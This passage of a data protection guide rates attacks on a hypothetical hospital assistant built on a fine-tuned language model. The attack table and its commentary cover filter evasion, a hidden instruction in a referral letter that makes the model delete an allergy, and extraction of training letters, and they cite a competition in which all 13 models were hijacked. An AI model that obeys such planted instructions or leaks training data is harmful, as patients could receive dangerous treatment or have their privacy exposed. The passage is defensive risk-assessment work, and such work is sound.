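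This check also protects the hospital's own operations, because an authority that finds the training unlawful can order the developer to erase the data or even the model. The hospital should therefore be able to switch to another model. If the model is anonymous, unlawful training shouldn't affect the lawfulness of its later use, but the developer would have to prove the anonymity.

A supplier that only runs the model on the hospital's instructions is a processor. It must secure its systems, help with the DPIA and report breaches. If it uses the hospital's prompts to train its own products, it becomes a controller for that use, and the hospital needs a legal basis for handing over the data.

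Replacing patients' names with codes doesn't change the supplier's role. Under the draft anonymisation guidelines, whether data is personal for a processor depends on whether the controller can identify people from it. The hospital can still match the codes to patients, so the supplier is processing personal data even if it can't identify anyone itself.

### The hospital assistant, rated

Suppose the hospital launches only the staff version at first, on a supplier's servers. Its initial plan includes individual logins, a search limited to the current patient's file, a doctor's approval before any letter goes out, and an interface without token probabilities. Each pair of ratings in the table gives severity, then likelihood, and the first pair reflects these measures.

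| Attack | Feared event | People affected | Inherent risk | Added measure | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion: disguised wording gets a relative's illness past the output filter | Illegitimate access | Relatives mentioned in the file | Significant, limited | Leave family history out of the prompt unless the doctor asks for it | Significant, negligible |
| Reprogramming: an instruction in a referral letter deletes an allergy | Unwanted modification | The patient whose file contains the letter | Maximum, significant | Remove the assistant's write access; let ordinary software copy allergies and doses into letters | Significant, limited |
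| Denial of service: very long requests block the assistant | Disappearance (temporary) | Patients waiting for letters | Limited, significant | Token quotas; a standard template for urgent letters | Limited, limited |
| Membership inference: an engineer tests whether a letter was in the training data | Illegitimate access | Patients with letters among the 40,000 | Limited, limited | Give only two engineers access to the weights; log every download | Limited, negligible |
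| Model inversion, here as training data extraction: a staff member gets the model to repeat a letter | Illegitimate access | The same patients, especially those with many letters | Maximum, limited | Leave out psychiatric and addiction letters; remove names, addresses and repeated text | Significant, limited |
| Model extraction: someone imitates the assistant through queries | None directly | Nobody directly | Negligible, limited | None | Negligible, limited |
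| Theft of live data: intruders copy stored prompts from the supplier | Illegitimate access | Every patient in the stored prompts | Maximum, significant | Replace names with codes; delete prompts within a day | Significant, limited |

The evasion entry is about relatives because the search restriction already keeps other patients' files out of the prompt. A patient's file may still say that their mother has Huntington's disease, which is inherited, and a leak could seriously harm the mother or her other children. The likelihood of a leak is limited because staff who can already open the file gain little by tricking the filter. Leaving family history out of the prompt reduces the likelihood further, since there is usually no information about relatives left to leak, but any leak would be just as harmful.

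Reprogramming has maximum severity because penicillin can kill an allergic patient. Its likelihood is significant because every clinic that sends referrals can get text into a file, and participants in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues hijacked all 13 models. After the change, the model no longer handles the allergy list or the doses. A hidden instruction could still delay treatment by putting a wrong follow-up date in a letter, but only if the doctor also missed the error. Severity therefore falls to significant and likelihood to limited.

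Denial of service has limited severity because staff can write urgent letters from the ordinary records. Its likelihood is significant because a busy morning can overload the assistant even without an attacker. Quotas reduce this likelihood, but patients would still wait for non-urgent letters during an outage.

Membership inference has limited severity because it reveals only that a patient stayed at a hospital with many kinds of ward. Its likelihood is limited because an attacker needs the model's weights or token probabilities. The likelihood falls to negligible once only two engineers have access to them and the hospital logs what those engineers download.

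The extraction rating needs test results. Suppose the hospital picks 5,000 of the 40,000 letters at random and calculates from the weights that the model has at least an even chance of reproducing 12 of them within 3,000 attempts each. That suggests about 96 such letters in the whole collection. Severity is maximum because a patient could lose their job or family over a leaked psychiatric letter, and nobody can undo the disclosure. Likelihood is limited because a staff member would need to have the start of the letter and make thousands of attempts under their own name.

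The hospital then leaves out the most sensitive letters, removes identifying details and repeated text, and fine-tunes again. This time, none of 5,000 random letters reaches the threshold, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 5,000, or roughly 24 letters in 40,000. The likelihood therefore stays at limited. Severity falls only to significant, because a letter from another ward may mention HIV or a rare disease that identifies the patient. The model also can't be considered anonymous on the basis of this result, since one identifiable patient is enough to make the weights personal data.

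Imitation of the assistant harms the hospital or its supplier rather than patients, so severity is negligible. An attacker would need many letters to train a good copy, so likelihood is limited. Theft of the weight files needs a separate row, with the same severity as the extraction row.

Live data has maximum severity because the files are complete, current and named. If 600 staff each make 20 requests a day, the supplier receives 12,000 requests per working day. If it keeps them for a month (21 working days), an intruder could copy about 250,000. Likelihood is significant because intruders have already taken chats from such a supplier, Fireworks AI. If the supplier deletes requests within a day, an intruder could steal at most about 12,000 at once. If the requests also omit names, the intruder would need local knowledge to identify most patients. Severity falls only to significant, because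 some patients would still be recognisable from their illness and the dates of their stay.

That last reduction depends on how well the software replaces names. It can easily handle the name field, but a scanned referral letter may mention "Mrs Martin's daughter" mid-sentence. If the software misses a name in 1% of requests, the supplier receives 120 requests a day that contain a name. The hospital should measure the miss rate before it lowers the rating. If the software misses too many names, severity stays at maximum, and limited likelihood is then too high under the hospital's own rule. The hospital would have to run the model on its own machines, find another remedy, abandon the project or consult the authority.

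If the codes work well, every residual risk is within the hospital's limits. The hospital should then proceed, provided all the added measures are working on launch day. Another hospital could defend different ratings, especially for likelihood.

### How the extraction rating changes when patients get access

Six months later, the hospital wants to give 30,000 patients access to the restricted version. The search software will show each patient only their own file, but the answers will come from the same fine-tuned model, so the hospital has to reassess the likelihood of extraction.

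The likelihood rises from limited to significant. The number of people who can query the model grows from 600 to 30,600, and the hospital can't discipline patients as it can employees. Some patients will have a strong interest in one particular person, such as a former partner, and may have an old letter that makes a good prompt. Quotas slow them down, but they can spread their attempts over several weeks. Severity stays at significant because the letters contain the same information as before.

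The risk's severity and likelihood are both significant, which puts it above the hospital's limit. The simplest solution is to run the patient version on the original general-purpose model, without the fine-tuning. That model was never trained on the 40,000 letters, so patients can't extract them from it, and the likelihood falls to negligible. Its answers may sound less like the hospital's own letters, but the system prompt can correct much of that, and a patient asking about a blood test probably won't mind the difference.

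The hospital has to update the DPIA before the first patient logs in. It should also reassess the other rows. Denial of service, for example, becomes more likely with 30,000 more users, and an outage would affect patients directly.

### Problems that don't need an attacker

The hospital can break data protection law even if its assistant resists every attack in the table. It collected the discharge letters to treat patients, and training a model on them is a further purpose. The hospital needs a legal basis for this and, because the letters contain health data, an exception to the general ban on processing such data. No security test can establish whether it has them. Opinion 28/2024 doesn't settle this either, because the EDPB expressly leaves the rules on sensitive data, automated decisions and DPIAs out of its analysis.

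The assistant can also harm patients through ordinary mistakes. It could invent a follow-up appointment in a letter even if nobody tampered with anything. The template has a place for data quality requirements and thresholds. The hospital could have doctors compare 500 drafts with the patient files and set a maximum error rate for doses, dates and diagnoses.

The assessment needs separate checks for patients' rights. A patient may ask what data the hospital holds about them, request a correction or object to the use of their letters for training. The hospital can't respond properly unless it kept a list of the letters it used. It must also tell patients about this use so that they can object.

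The assistant may not be necessary. The EDPB expects evidence that the processing works and that no less intrusive option would be enough. If a standard template filled in by ordinary software produced acceptable letters for routine cataract operations, the hospital would find it hard to justify sending those patients' files to a language model.

LINDDUN, the method for finding privacy threats, covers more of this ground than the attack table. Each part of its name stands for a type of threat:

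- Linking combines pieces of data about a person, such as a patient's questions over several months.
- Identifying reveals who someone is, perhaps through a rare diagnosis in a letter without a name.
- Non-repudiation means that a person can't deny something, for instance because a log proves that they asked about addiction treatment.
- Detecting means learning that data about someone exists, as when a refusal shows that a patient has a restricted psychiatric file.
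- Data disclosure covers excessive collection, storage or sharing, such as sending a whole file when one test result would do.
- Unawareness and unintervenability leave people uninformed or unable to influence what happens to their data.
- Non-compliance is a failure to follow the law, the organisation's own policies or good practice.

STRIDE lists repudiation as a threat, while LINDDUN lists non-repudiation. A security analyst therefore wants logs that prove which doctor approved a letter, but a privacy analyst worries that the same logs record what a patient asked. The hospital can satisfy both by keeping detailed logs of staff approvals and deleting the content of patients' questions much sooner.

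The version of LINDDUN that Liao and colleagues adapted for generative AI is a better starting point for section 3.1 of the template than the attack table, because many of its threats can arise from normal use. But it can't replace the table, because LINDDUN is a privacy method and has no category for an assistant that stops working. An analyst who considers only its seven threat types could also miss a wrong dose in a letter. Even if the analyst finds a legal problem under non-compliance, the hospital still needs a lawyer to say whether the training had a valid legal basis.
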